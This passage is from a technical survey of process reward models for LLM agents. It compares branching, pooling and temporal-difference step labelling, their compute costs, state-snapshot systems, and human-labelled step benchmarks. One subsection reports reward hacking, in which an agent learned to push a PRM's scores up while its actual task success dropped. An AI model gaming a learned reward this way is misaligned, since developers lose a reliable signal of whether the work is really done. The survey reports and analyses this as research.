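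The researchers labelled about 440,000 solutions without human annotators and trained a PRM on them. Labels based on four continuations per step were correct for 86% of the 160 steps that people checked by hand. They acknowledged that generating the continuations takes a lot of compute and that the labels contain errors.

A partial maths solution is only text, so a model can continue it from any point. An agent's steps also change files, programs or web pages, so the system has to restore the environment to the same intermediate state before each continuation.

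### Why branching gets expensive

In a trajectory of *T* steps, a continuation from step *t* has about *T* − *t* steps left to run. With *K* continuations from every step, the total is

extra steps = *K* × [(*T* − 1) + (*T* − 2) + … + 0] = *K* × *T*(*T* − 1) / 2

Dividing by *T* gives *K*(*T* − 1) / 2 extra steps per scored step. With eight continuations and a 50-step trajectory, that is 196 extra steps per scored step, or 9,800 for the whole trajectory. The per-step figure is 44 for a 12-step trajectory and 796 for a 200-step one. A longer trajectory has more steps to score, and the continuations from its early steps are also longer.

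The working estimate for the environment is 0.1 cents per step, and the DeepSWE run suggests about 0.5 cents per step for the GPUs. The GPU figure includes training, so it is somewhat high for continuations alone. At the combined 0.6 cents per step, branching costs about $1.18 per scored step, two to three thousand times as much as SeekJudge's tokens. The trajectory costs only 30 cents. The table shows how much a developer can save by changing the procedure.

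| Procedure for a 50-step trajectory | Extra steps | Extra steps per scored step | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight continuations from every step | 9,800 | 196 | $59 |
| The same, but continuations need only half the remaining steps | 4,900 | 98 | $29 |
| The same as the first, but sampling stops at the first success | 2,440 | 49 | $15 |
| Four continuations from every step | 4,900 | 98 | $29 |
| One continuation from every step | 1,225 | 25 | $7 |
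| Eight continuations from every fifth step | 1,800 | 180 | $11 |
| Two continuations from every fifth step | 450 | 45 | $2.70 |

Stopping at the first success works only with hard estimation. At the table's assumed success rate of 50%, the system needs two continuations on average. At 10%, it needs 5.7, so the saving is smallest on the hardest tasks. The continuations also have to run one after another, which takes longer. Failed continuations can use more compute than successful ones, because an agent that is stuck may keep going until it reaches the step limit.

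Scoring every fifth step cuts total compute by more than 80% but hardly changes the compute per score. Using fewer continuations lowers both but makes the scores less accurate. If the true value of a step is 0.5, a soft estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of 0.18, and an estimate from one continuation has a standard error of 0.5. Measuring whether a single step raised the chance of success from 50% to 60%, with a standard error of five points, would take about 200 continuations from before the step and 200 from after it. A PRM can learn from much noisier labels because it trains on many examples.

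The delay can also be long. According to *ProAct* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters takes 3–6 seconds to produce one step, so 196 steps in a row would take 10–20 minutes. Running continuations in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the compute. ProAct instead uses random moves to finish each attempt. In the number puzzle 2048, this allows more than 1,000 continuations in under three seconds, and it works because even random play earns a meaningful score. Random shell commands would almost never repair the date parser, so nearly every step would get a value of zero.

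Branching can still improve training where steps take little compute. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *TSR*, use continuations to decide which partial attempts to keep while generating training data, then train on the ordinary task reward. On WebShop, their 3-billion-parameter agent reached 82.9% success, compared with 72.8% for a method that generated four times as many attempts as the baseline. They don't report how much compute the continuations took, so the comparison doesn't control for it. Two scores that need less compute did about as well in the same system. A learned value model that read only the environment's observations reached 81.4%, and a score based on progress through the task reached 85.3%.

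### Pooling trajectories instead of branching

The first AgentPRM, from Cornell University, gets its estimates from complete attempts. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, runs the agent several times on each task and groups the trajectories that pass through the same state and take the same action there. Suppose ten attempts start in the same kitchen, and the task is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. Six attempts go to the counter first, and four of those succeed. The other four go to a shelf first, and one succeeds. Ignoring a small discount for later rewards, the first action has a value of 0.67 and the second 0.25. In general,

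value of action *a* in state *s* = average later reward of the trajectories that took *a* in *s*

The system repeats three stages:

1. The current agent produces 10,000 trajectories, and a program calculates the values.
2. A PRM learns to predict those values.
3. The agent proposes different actions in recorded states, the PRM ranks them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A penalty keeps the agent close to the version that produced the trajectories.

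The third stage doesn't run the environment. If the 10,000 trajectories average 15 steps, as the starting agent's test attempts did, they total about 150,000 steps. Branching eight times from every step would have added another 8.4 million steps.

With pooling, you can't control how many continuations each estimate uses. Choudhury defines a state as the full history of observations and actions, so two attempts share a state only if they have been identical up to that point, which is common at the beginning and rare later on. Choudhury found that far fewer states had several visits than one. For a state with one visit, the label is the result of that one attempt, and the PRM has to learn from similar states whether the step was good.

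On ALFWorld, three iterations raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success on unfamiliar tasks from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8% and finally 88.1%. The last gain is about three of the roughly 134 test tasks, so it could be due to chance, but the overall improvement is much too large for that.

It is less clear that the PRM was necessary. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, GiGPO, which trains no PRM, brought a 1.5-billion-parameter agent to 88.7% on ALFWorld with 25,600 trajectories, while the Cornell system used 30,000. The comparison is rough because the starting models and test conditions differ, but it doesn't suggest that the PRM saved many rollouts.

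Some changes that needed almost no extra compute or annotation made a large difference. In the first iteration, Choudhury added a few lines to the prompt asking the agent to try out possible strategies. Success peaked at 84% instead of 73.9%, with the same PRM and 10,000 rollouts. A second iteration with 10,000 more rollouts did only slightly better. Starting half of the training examples from states an expert agent had visited raised the peak to 82%, though this requires an expert agent.

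### Reward hacking and the 70,000-rollout comparison

With a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts, the agent eventually learned to get high PRM scores instead of finishing tasks. After training step 400, its success rate fell from 82% to 70%, while the PRM reward kept rising. Choudhury also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge when the agent exploited one of them, but the scores all rose together.

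Too little data was one suspected cause of the hacking, and Choudhury set out to compare PRMs trained on 10,000 and 70,000 rollouts. The paper reports the hacking result only for 10,000, so it doesn't show whether more data prevents the problem. With 70,000 rollouts, it instead compares a PRM that learns absolute values with one that learns comparisons between actions, and the two perform about equally well.

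The paper is also inconsistent about how much data its main result needed. It describes the main experiment as using 10,000 rollouts per iteration and reaching 73.9% success after the first, but later attributes the same 73.9% to an agent trained with 70,000 rollouts. If 70,000 is correct and applies to every iteration, the three iterations used 210,000 rollouts instead of 30,000.

In another run with 10,000 rollouts, success dropped from 64% to 32% before it recovered, which Choudhury attributes to noise in the PRM. The remedy was to mix in a second estimate:

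new label = 0.5 × value under the current agent + 0.5 × advantage under a reference agent

The reference agent succeeded only 65% of the time, but its estimates were less noisy because 70,000 of its trajectories were available. With the mixed labels, success rose steadily to 82%. This is some evidence that more data helps, although the extra data came from a different agent and the formula also changed. Using these trajectories takes little compute only if a developer already has them.

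### Temporal-difference labels

The second *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025), from Fudan University and Ant Group, doesn't need attempts to share a state. The PRM's labels come partly from its own predictions, through a form of temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the ones that follow it. If the PRM gives an attempt a 40% chance of success after one step and a 70% chance after the next, the first estimate was probably too low.

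For each step *t*, the system calculates how much the prediction changed:

δₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*M*ₜ − *M*ₜ₋₁

*M*ₜ is the PRM's current prediction after step *t*, *r*ₜ is the reward at that step (zero until the end) and γ is a discount for later rewards. It then adds up the later changes, with less weight on more distant ones, to estimate the step's advantage:

*A*ₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The new label is *A*ₜ + *M*ₜ₋₁, except at the last step, where it is the actual outcome. Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.95. The PRM learns to predict each label and its difference from the previous one. This difference is meant to capture whether the step made progress. The system then recalculates the labels with the updated PRM.

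Suppose a WebShop agent searches, opens a product and buys it, and the PRM predicts 0.4 after the search and 0.5 after the agent opens the product. If γ is 1 and the actual outcome replaces the last prediction, the new labels for the three steps are 0.95, 0.98 and 1 when the purchase is correct, and 0.04, 0.03 and 0 when it is wrong. On such a short attempt, the labels therefore stay close to the final result. The PRM learns which steps are useful mainly by seeing similar steps in many successful and failed attempts.

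### The sampling comparison and the "8×" claim

Xi and colleagues compared their labeling method with branching on the same tasks. Their method used 16 complete attempts per task, while branching used one attempt and 16 continuations from each step. Branching needed 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop, 2.8 times on BabyAI (a simple grid world), and 1.5 times on mathematics.

These ratios are modest because the attempts were short and the two methods labelled different amounts of data. If every step uses the same number of tokens, the ratio for an attempt of *T* steps is

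branching / temporal difference = (8*T* − 7) / 16

The measured ratios then correspond to about five steps in WebShop and six or seven in BabyAI. At 50 steps, the ratio would be about 25. The temporal-difference method also labels all 16 attempts while branching labels only one, so branching used about 24 to 45 times as many tokens per labelled step, even in these short tasks.

The temporal-difference labels took less compute to produce and also led to slightly better PRMs. When each PRM chose the best of 64 attempts, the temporal-difference version succeeded on 74% of WebShop tasks and the branching version on 72%. Their BabyAI scores were 94.4 and 93.1. These differences are small, given about 100 test tasks in each environment. The gap was much larger in mathematics, 74.7% to 65.0%.

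The comparison was somewhat unfair to branching, because Xi and colleagues used hard estimation with 16 continuations. An agent that succeeds only 10% of the time from some state has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 tries, so most weak steps get the same label as strong ones. Soft estimation would have distinguished them using the same rollouts.

The paper's headline figure is that AgentPRM is more than eight times as compute-efficient as the baselines, which are a model trained to predict the final outcome and a model trained with the outcome as the label for every step. At test time, the agent makes several attempts at a task and the reward model picks the best one. The figure compares how many attempts the agent needs with each reward model to reach the same success rate. It does not include the cost of labels or training, where the measured saving is 1.5 to 2.8 times.

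Xi and colleagues tried reinforcement learning in BabyAI and TextCraft, a text game about crafting items. AgentPRM gave faster and more stable improvement than the other reward models. But the trainer used only the PRM's score for the last step, as a single reward for the whole trajectory. The experiment therefore supports using AgentPRM as an outcome reward, but it didn't test whether scores for individual steps would help in training.

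### What the labels cost at 50 steps

Pooling and temporal-difference estimation need no steps beyond those in the attempts. Labeling the attempts takes almost no extra compute if the agent would have made them anyway, but if a developer collects them only to train a PRM, each scored step takes as much compute as an ordinary step.

| Method | Extra steps per scored step | Cost per scored step |
|---|---|---|
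| Branching, 16 continuations | 392 | $2.35 |
| Branching, eight continuations | 196 | $1.18 |
| Pooling (Choudhury) | 0–1 | 0–0.6 cents |
| Temporal difference (Xi and colleagues) | 0–1 | 0–0.6 cents |

Labelling 10,000 trajectories costs about $3,000 with either AgentPRM method and $588,000 with eight-way branching. If the PRM then scores 512 rollouts in each of 100 updates, the labels add 0.12 cents per scored step with either AgentPRM method and 23 cents with branching. Training and running the PRM cost extra.

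### Noisy labels that go out of date

A rollout label depends on the agent that continues from the step as well as on the step itself. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of labeling error in mathematics. A wrong step can get a high value because the model later corrects the mistake, and a correct step can get a low value because the model makes a mistake afterwards.

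When Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human judgements, only 61–67% of the labels were right. This is far below the 86% in *Math-Shepherd*, probably because the problems and models were different. Labels from a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, were still only 63% accurate. Xie and colleagues then had a language model read the successful continuations and discard those in which the solver had explicitly corrected the step. This raised label accuracy to 67–71% and the resulting PRM's average F1 on a test of finding errors in solutions from 30.4 to 44.3. Replacing labels that differed strongly from the PRM's own predictions raised F1 to 57.4.

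For agents, a high value after a mistake can be correct. Xi and colleagues point out that an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can often go back. If it nearly always recovers, its chance of success is still high, and a label meant to predict success should reflect that. But the label would not discourage the wasted step, which matters if the developer wants the agent to finish tasks efficiently rather than just finish more of them.

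Dependence on the agent is a problem under either goal because training changes the agent. Suppose an early version runs the full test suite, misreads the long output and usually fails, so running the suite gets a low label. A later version may be able to read the output and fix the bug, but a PRM trained on the old labels would still discourage the step. *Math-Shepherd* had a similar problem because its reward model was too weak for the improved solver.

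This is why Choudhury keeps the agent close to the previous version and collects new rollouts in every iteration, which makes the labels a recurring expense. If each set of 10,000 trajectories costs $3,000, replacing the labels after every ten updates rather than every hundred raises the cost per scored step from 0.12 to 1.2 cents. A general judge model avoids this problem because its verdict doesn't depend on how the current agent would continue.

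More recent work tries to eliminate the extra rollouts. In *SPRM*, Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) first train a small model to predict whether a complete solution is correct, then calculate how much each step contributed to the prediction. A second score measures whether similar steps in other solutions led to success more often than average. This resembles Choudhury's pooling, except that the steps only have to be similar.

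SPRM learned from *Math-Shepherd*'s solutions without using their rollout labels. On the same kind of error-finding test, it reached an average F1 of 60.0, compared with 31.9 for the original PRM. Part of that gap may come from SPRM's newer base model. A PRM with that same base model, using the final outcome as the label for every step, scored 35.5, so the method probably accounts for most of the improvement. Bao and colleagues tested SPRM on mathematics and code generation, where no environment responds between steps.

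### From text games to real software

Both AgentPRM systems used lightweight environments and short attempts, with limits of 30 steps in ALFWorld, 20 in BabyAI and TextCraft, and 6 in WebShop. Their results therefore don't show how well the labels would work for a coding agent that takes 50 steps in a container.

Pooling would probably be affected most. In ALFWorld, many attempts begin with the same few commands and get identical replies. In a repository, agents word their searches differently, edit different lines and get output in which times and file paths vary. Exact histories would rarely recur after the first few steps, so nearly every label would be the outcome of a single attempt.

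Temporal-difference labels don't require repeated states, but they depend more on the PRM's own predictions as attempts get longer. With λ at 0.95 and no discount, the actual outcome has a weight of 77% in the first step's label when an attempt has six steps, 38% when it has 20, and 8% when it has 50. The PRM's predictions make up the rest. A higher λ would give the outcome more weight, but the labels would then vary more by chance between attempts.

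## Branching from saved states in software engineering tasks

Branching avoids both problems because each continuation starts from the step being scored and ends with a real test result. For a coding agent, though, the system first has to restore the state at that step. By step 31 of the date-parser task, the agent may have edited several files, installed a package outside the repository and left a server running. A continuation from step 31 needs the edited files, the package, the running server and the text the agent had read by then.

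Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, explain why files and running processes have to be restored together. If the system restores only the files, a running process still holds data in memory that no longer exists on disk. If it restores only the process, the files have changed since the process last read them.

### Replaying actions and saving states

The simplest way to return to the state after action 30 is to start a fresh container and rerun the first 30 actions. This needs no special software, but it takes longer for later steps, and a command that depends on the time or the network may give a different result. On recorded tree searches over SWE-bench tasks, Dong and colleagues measured an average of 14.2 seconds for each return to an earlier state. Copying files took 4% of that time, restarting the agent's program and reloading its indexes 45%, and rerunning the actions 51%.

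A system can instead save a snapshot of the whole virtual machine, including its memory. The sandbox systems E2B and CubeSandbox do this, and already store only what has changed since the last snapshot. They still have to pause the machine and, after a restore, wait for the agent's program to respond.

DeltaBox saves the changes from inside a running machine. In the recorded searches, an average step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the process memory. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of edits and puts an empty layer on top for new ones, so going back only requires switching to an older stack of layers. To save the process, it makes a frozen copy that shares memory with the original until one of them changes it. The table gives average times.

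| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | – | 14.2 s |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

Each virtual-machine snapshot blocked the agent for 0.7 to 1.3 seconds, depending on the repository. DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the model's next action, so its 11-millisecond saves add no delay. The frozen copies take up memory, and memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 saves without cleanup. DeltaBox can limit this by skipping saves after commands that only read files, which accounted for 77% of the saves, and rerunning those commands if it has to return to one of those points.

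*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also saves only changed memory and files, and it adds a way to reverse changes on remote services, which DeltaBox does not reverse. Before an agent changes a remote database, for example, Planarian records the old rows so it can restore them. It rejects requests that it can't reverse. This works for returning to an earlier state, but branches running in parallel would all change the same database, so they need one that can itself branch.

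Planarian added 1–3% to the time of system-administration and build tasks, compared with 20–59% for full snapshots. In a tree search, full snapshots took ten times as long as Planarian's but made the search just 9% slower, because most of the snapshotting happened while the model was generating text. Dong and colleagues found that the snapshot method had a much larger effect on search time. Searches with E2B took 1.64 to 1.86 times as long as the model calls and actions alone, while DeltaBox added 1–2%. In their tests the agent had to wait for the virtual-machine snapshots, whereas Guo and colleagues overlapped both kinds of snapshot with two model calls for every branch.

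A simpler solution is to have no processes to save. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forbids background processes in its training system, so nothing the agent started is still running when a step ends. The system then needs to save only the changed disk blocks after every step.

Returning to a saved state costs little. At Amazon's container prices, 14.2 seconds of replay costs 0.04 to 0.08 cents, plus about 1.2 cents if an H100 sits idle throughout. A 25-step continuation costs about 15 cents at the combined estimate of 0.6 cents per step. Nearly all of the money goes on continuations, so faster snapshots can't make it affordable to run eight of them from every step. The two training methods below save money by branching at only a few steps.

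Dong and colleagues also estimate that DeltaBox's fast copying would keep GPUs busy for 95–97% of each training round, compared with 47–67% for the two virtual-machine systems. But in their calculation for 64 attempts, creating the sandboxes and generating the text took less than four seconds in total with DeltaBox, so coding attempts that last several minutes would gain far less.

### Branching Policy Optimization: comparing siblings

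He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization* (BPO), build the comparison group for GRPO-style training out of branches:

1. The agent makes one complete attempt at the task.
2. The system finds the steps at which the model was least certain what to do, measured by the entropy of its predictions. It normally picks four.
3. It restores the sandbox at each of these steps, samples alternative actions and lets the agent finish from each one.
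4. It compares the original action with its alternatives, which He and colleagues call siblings.

The advantage of each sibling is

advantage = its own return − average return of the other siblings

Suppose the agent deletes a needed line at step 31 and the attempt fails. BPO tries three other actions from the same state; two succeed and one fails. The deletion gets 0 − 2/3 = −0.67, and each successful alternative gets 1 − 1/3 = +0.67. All four continuations share a useful discovery the agent made at step 12, so the comparison doesn't penalize it.

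Sharing the earlier steps also makes the comparison less noisy. If both methods use groups of *K* returns,

variance with siblings = variance with separate attempts − *K* / (*K* − 1) × *V*

where *V* is the variance in the chance of success that comes from the steps before the branch. Say half of all attempts open the right file early and then succeed 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 20% of the time. With groups of four, separate attempts give an advantage with a variance of 0.33. Siblings that branch after the file search give 0.21, or 36% less. In training, the measured variance of BPO's gradient was 42–58% of GRPO's.

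BPO then passes some of the credit back to earlier steps, shrinking it by 5% for each step. The most natural reading of the formula gives the discovery at step 12 a credit of −0.25 for the mistake at step 31. He and colleagues report that passing credit back improved success by about 2 points. That improvement is hard to explain because they also prove that the siblings' advantages average zero at any given state, so on average the credit shouldn't distinguish good earlier steps from bad ones.

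The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter agent, averaged over three training runs. VinePPO also runs continuations from intermediate steps, but it picks the steps at random and uses the results to estimate each step's value.

| Task | GRPO | VinePPO | BPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 62.1% | 63.5% | 67.8% |
| ALFWorld | 60.5% | 61.2% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 24.0% | 25.1% | 29.8% |

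Results depend heavily on which steps are chosen for branching. On WebShop, branching at random steps gave 64.5%, and branching where the model was most certain gave 60.8%, below GRPO. When the model is certain, it tends to repeat the same output, so the branches are nearly identical and there is little to compare.

On SWE-bench, a snapshot took 1.9 seconds and an average attempt took 182 seconds, so four snapshots add about 4% to an attempt's running time. BPO reached GRPO's final success rate in 47.6 hours on eight A100s, while GRPO took 74.1 hours. That saves 212 GPU-hours, or about $625 at the H100 price, which is probably higher than the A100 price.

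He and colleagues summarise the savings as 38% fewer gradient steps and 35–40% less wall-clock time. Wall-clock savings were 36% on SWE-bench and 39% on WebShop, but 33% on ALFWorld, which is below that range. The 38% figure compares 1,840 updates with 3,000. Since the SWE-bench runs lasted 5,000 updates, the figure seems to apply to the two simpler tasks, WebShop and ALFWorld.

The claim of equal compute is also imprecise. It refers to the number of final results per task, which was eight for GRPO. Four branch points with three alternatives each would give BPO 13, and He and colleagues say only that they sampled from these to match GRPO's eight. Extra attempts probably don't explain the gain, though, because on WebShop a version with 13 results and no branching reached 62.4%, almost the same as GRPO with eight.

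### Counterfactual Rollout Replay: one alternative per step

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (CRR), try just one alternative at each chosen step. They choose up to four steps per attempt with this score:

score = uncertainty × (1 + 0.6 × *w*)

The weight *w* is 1 for a file edit, 0.75 for a shell command, 0.25 for a focused test and 0 for reading a file, so the system favours actions that change the repository. It ignores the final submission and any step at which the model was nearly certain. On a sample of training attempts, the chosen steps were about three times as likely as random ones to be the agent's first contact with a file that the correct fix changes.

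The system restores the state before each chosen step, samples a different action and lets the agent finish. The step's advantage is then

advantage = result of the original attempt − result of the alternative

Each result is 1 or 0, so the step gets +1, 0 or −1. All other steps keep the ordinary group-based advantage. The alternative is used only for comparison, whereas BPO also trains on its siblings.

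In one example, the agent had to fix a numerical-precision bug. At step 3 it opened the test file, found the relevant tolerance and went on to solve the task. In the alternative branch, it opened the documentation instead and failed, so step 3 received +1. In another example, the agent's edit at step 6 contained a typo in an error message. An alternative edit with the correct message passed, so the original step received −1.

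A single comparison can easily be wrong. If the original action leads to success 60% of the time and the alternative 50%, the better action gets +1 in 30% of comparisons, −1 in 20% and 0 in the other 50%. Training has to average over many labels. Li and colleagues tested different ways to use four continuations per attempt. Four steps with one alternative each (36.2%) did better than one step with four alternatives (35.0%). Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference may be partly chance.

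The comparison also assumes that the environment behaves the same way each time. Before training, Li and colleagues ran the correct solution to every task three times and discarded tasks whose tests gave different results, which removed 7–9% of the candidates. They also froze the versions of all downloadable packages and recorded web responses to replay them. Branching requires this one-time preparation, but the GPU-hours below don't include it.

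### What the H100-hours paid for

These process rewards need no human labels or trained reward model, so Li and colleagues call them free, but they require a lot of computation. The table shows the H100-hours for one run of a 14-billion-parameter agent with 24,000 ordinary attempts. SWE-TRACE is a PRM that scores steps against a list of criteria. The success rates are averages of three runs.

| | GRPO | SWE-TRACE | CRR |
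|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempts | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| Step scoring | 0 | 45 | 133 |
| Model updates | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Total H100-hours | 188 | 233 | 321 |
| Cost at $2.95 per hour | $555 | $687 | $947 |
| Success on SWE-bench Verified | 36.4% | 39.1% | 41.7% |

The 133 hours cost $392. If every attempt had four branches, each branch cost 0.41 cents, about a fifth of the 2 cents for an ordinary attempt. These attempts were unusually cheap because the agent wrote only about 3,200 tokens in each. At the same ratio, a branch from the 30-cent reference trajectory would cost about 6 cents, and four would add 24 cents. Spread over all 50 steps, this is about 0.5 cents per step, compared with $1.18 per step for running eight continuations from every step, but branching gives only four steps per attempt their own score.

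Saving and restoring states took more than half of the extra time. In a timed batch of 64 attempts, it took 36 seconds, compared with 28 for the continuations and 6 for their tests. This share is far larger than in BPO's SWE-bench runs, probably because Li and colleagues' agent generates so little text. Faster snapshots would help much more here than one would expect from the earlier example of a 15-cent continuation.

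SWE-TRACE gained 2.7 points over GRPO with 45 extra H100-hours, or about 17 per point, while CRR needed about 25 per point. By this measure the PRM used compute more efficiently, but later points may be harder to gain, and Li and colleagues did not train SWE-TRACE for as long as CRR. Using both raised success to 44.9%, so the two signals are at least partly complementary.

A fairer test of CRR gives GRPO the same total time. Li and colleagues continued the GRPO runs until they had also used 40 hours on eight H100s, for a total of 37,824 attempts. Success rose only from 36.4% to 36.7%, whereas CRR had reached 37.2% after ten hours, or about $237 of compute. This is the best evidence so far that paying for step-level rewards can beat spending the same money on more attempts, although it covers only one model and one benchmark.

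The advantage depends on how much compute branching takes. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues gave each method 48 H100-hours and artificially increased the compute needed to save states, restore them and run the continuations. GRPO reached 33.4%.

| Cost of branching | Ordinary attempts completed | CRR success | Lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | about 6,000 | 36.2% | +2.8 points |
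| Doubled | about 4,312 | 34.8% | +1.4 points |
| Quadrupled | about 2,760 | 33.2% | −0.2 points |

Each of these results comes from a single training run. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison at the actual cost with three runs per method and got nearly the same results, averaging 36.2% and 33.3%, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.7 points. This makes the lead at the actual cost fairly reliable. The 1.4-point lead at double the cost is less certain because it is about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs, so the break-even point could be lower or higher than the table suggests.

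The three-run experiment also tested a variant that used the branches to replace failed attempts in the training data with successful alternatives, when there were any. This variant reached 34.4%, about a point above GRPO and 1.8 points below CRR. Most of CRR's gain in this experiment therefore seems to come from the step scores rather than from finding more successful attempts.

### When fresh attempts do better

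Branching can also perform much worse than starting again. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) compared the two as ways for an already trained model to solve tasks, without further training. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 five times on each of five tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with a budget of one million tokens per run. In one version, the agent made up to three attempts from scratch. In the other, it made one attempt, and up to two new agents then continued from promising snapshots of that attempt.

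Fresh attempts succeeded in 17 of the 25 runs, and attempts from snapshots succeeded in 6. Graviet works at Daytona, which sells the snapshots, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain this result. Five tasks and one model are a small sample, but the gap is large.

Graviet and Shah identify several causes. The first attempt and its continuations had to share one budget, so some ran out of tokens. Snapshots preserved mistakes as well as progress, and new agents often kept working around a bad edit. The system chose snapshots by signs of activity, such as file edits, which didn't always mean progress. The new agents received the machine but not the earlier conversation, so they might have to relearn how the repository and its tests worked. One such agent used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000 over 11.

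Few of these problems apply directly to BPO and CRR. Their continuations keep the earlier conversation, so the agent knows how it reached the current state. A failed continuation is still useful because it shows how the original action compares with another. Choosing where to branch remains difficult, as BPO's results with badly chosen steps show.

Snapshots did much better on a task that Graviet and Shah designed to need them, in which essential progress was stored in a database outside the repository. With 200,000 tokens left, agents solved it in four of five runs when they started from a full snapshot, but never when they started from scratch or from the saved code changes. On one of the ordinary tasks, restoring the code changes or replaying the commands was enough in all four runs tested, so a training system for tasks of that kind may not need full snapshots.

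Liu and colleagues' results help explain why branching sometimes works as a search method. On the benchmark DeepSWE (not the Together AI agent of the same name), GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of tasks in one attempt and 68.1% within four fresh attempts. SPROUT lets the model read the test failures, choose where to go back and write the first new action. With SPROUT, the model solved 85.8% of tasks and used less than half as many tokens as the four attempts. This comparison favors SPROUT because the fresh attempts had no access to the test failures. When the researchers removed the first new action, success fell to 49.6%, so restoring a state helped little unless the agent also had a better idea of what to do next.

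SPROUT has also improved training, though it doesn't score individual steps. For each task, the agent makes two full attempts and three continuations of each, and the trainer uses all eight. If both full attempts fail, the model gets the same kind of help from the test failures, but the trainer removes the failure analysis from the training text. Because six of the eight attempts start partway through, an update took 2.28 hours instead of 3.77.

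The 27-billion-parameter agent trained with SPROUT beat one trained with ordinary GRPO by 7 to 25 points on three benchmarks. Part of that gap is because GRPO made the agent worse than the untrained model on two of them, lowering success on Terminal-Bench from 49.4% to 39.3%. The SPROUT agent scored higher than the untrained model by 3.5 points on DeepSWE, 14.6 on Terminal-Bench and 21.6 on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard.

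## Human labels for agent steps: from PRM800K to CUAStepBench

Branching measures a step's effect by running the agent again. A person can instead read the record of an attempt and label each step, which needs no GPUs but takes a lot of time. People made the first large set of step labels for language models, PRM800K. OpenAI released it with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), and it has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 mathematics solutions.

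PRM800K's annotators gave a step −1 if it was wrong, 0 if it was acceptable but made no progress, and +1 if it was correct and useful. In the first phase, they often rated several possible next steps, and if all were wrong they could write their own. In the second phase, they rated complete solutions and stopped at the first mistake. OpenAI chose these solutions using its best process reward model so far. Every annotator answered the same 30 screening questions, and OpenAI later mixed in solutions with known labels to check their work.

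The dataset records how long annotators spent on each solution, but not what they earned. In OpenAI's published example, an annotator took 278 seconds to rate seven candidate steps, or about 40 seconds each. The instructions suggest this pace is fairly typical, since annotators could rate a step as good only if they could verify it in about 30 seconds. At 40 seconds per label, labeling the full dataset would take about 8,800 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person.

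### Why agent steps take longer to label

An annotator can check a line of algebra by reading it, but to judge the edit at step 31 of the date-parser task, they have to know what the file contained by then and which other modules used the deleted line.

Annotators sometimes can't judge a step from the record alone. When agents in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* failed to find information on the web, annotators had to visit the same websites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. For coding agents, *CodeTracer* (2026) gave annotators the correct solution and access to the environment so that they could test unclear cases.

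Agents can also recover from mistakes, so annotators can't stop at the first one. If the agent restores the deleted line at step 35, its later steps may be good. Other mistakes can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person, and annotators have to tell reversible mistakes from permanent ones.

The value of a step may also depend on what happens later. A search at step 5 can look pointless until the agent uses one of its results at step 12. Developers therefore need a rule for how far ahead annotators should look, and different rules produce different labels for the same attempt.

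### CUAStepBench

The benchmark that Wan and colleagues built to test SeekJudge has 278 attempts in 177 applications. Human annotators judged each attempt and labeled each of the 5,634 steps correct or wrong. A step is wrong only if it harms the final result or a later step uses its faulty output. A detour that the agent recovers from counts as correct, so the annotator has to follow the attempt to its end.

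Wan and colleagues started with more than 300 candidates and checked them as follows:

1. The same annotator checked every label twice.
2. Codex audited the labels and flagged 51 as suspicious.
3. Two annotators reviewed the flagged labels. They corrected 12 and discarded 7 cases on which they still disagreed after discussion.
4. An independent expert judged all 278 final attempts once, without seeing the labels.

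The annotators left the other 32 flagged labels unchanged, so the model's audit helped find possible errors but would have been a poor way to correct them automatically. The second check by the same annotator probably catches slips, but an annotator who misunderstood an application is likely to repeat the mistake.

The independent expert agreed with 80.9% of the final verdicts, which leaves about 53 attempts in dispute. This is partly because the benchmark contains mostly hard cases. Wan and colleagues kept attempts on which SeekJudge's larger teacher models had little confidence in either success or failure. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary attempts, but a developer who pays an expert for a single pass over difficult ones should expect many debatable verdicts.

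The step labels have no comparable figure. The expert judged only whole attempts. The audit also seems to have covered mainly verdicts, because Wan and colleagues report the 12 corrections as 4.3% of the benchmark, which matches 12 out of 278 attempts. It is therefore unclear how much of SeekJudge's weak score on individual steps comes from errors in the human labels.

### AgentProcessBench

In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled every step. The benchmark covers text-based agents that search the web, call programs and talk to customers, with five models attempting each of 200 tasks.

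| | CUAStepBench | AgentProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 278 | 1,000 |
| Labelled steps | 5,634 | 8,509 |
| Average steps per attempt | 20 | 8.5 |
| Step labels | Correct, wrong | +1, 0, −1 |
| Annotators per step | One, who checked twice | Two |
| Human agreement on steps | Not reported | 89.1% |

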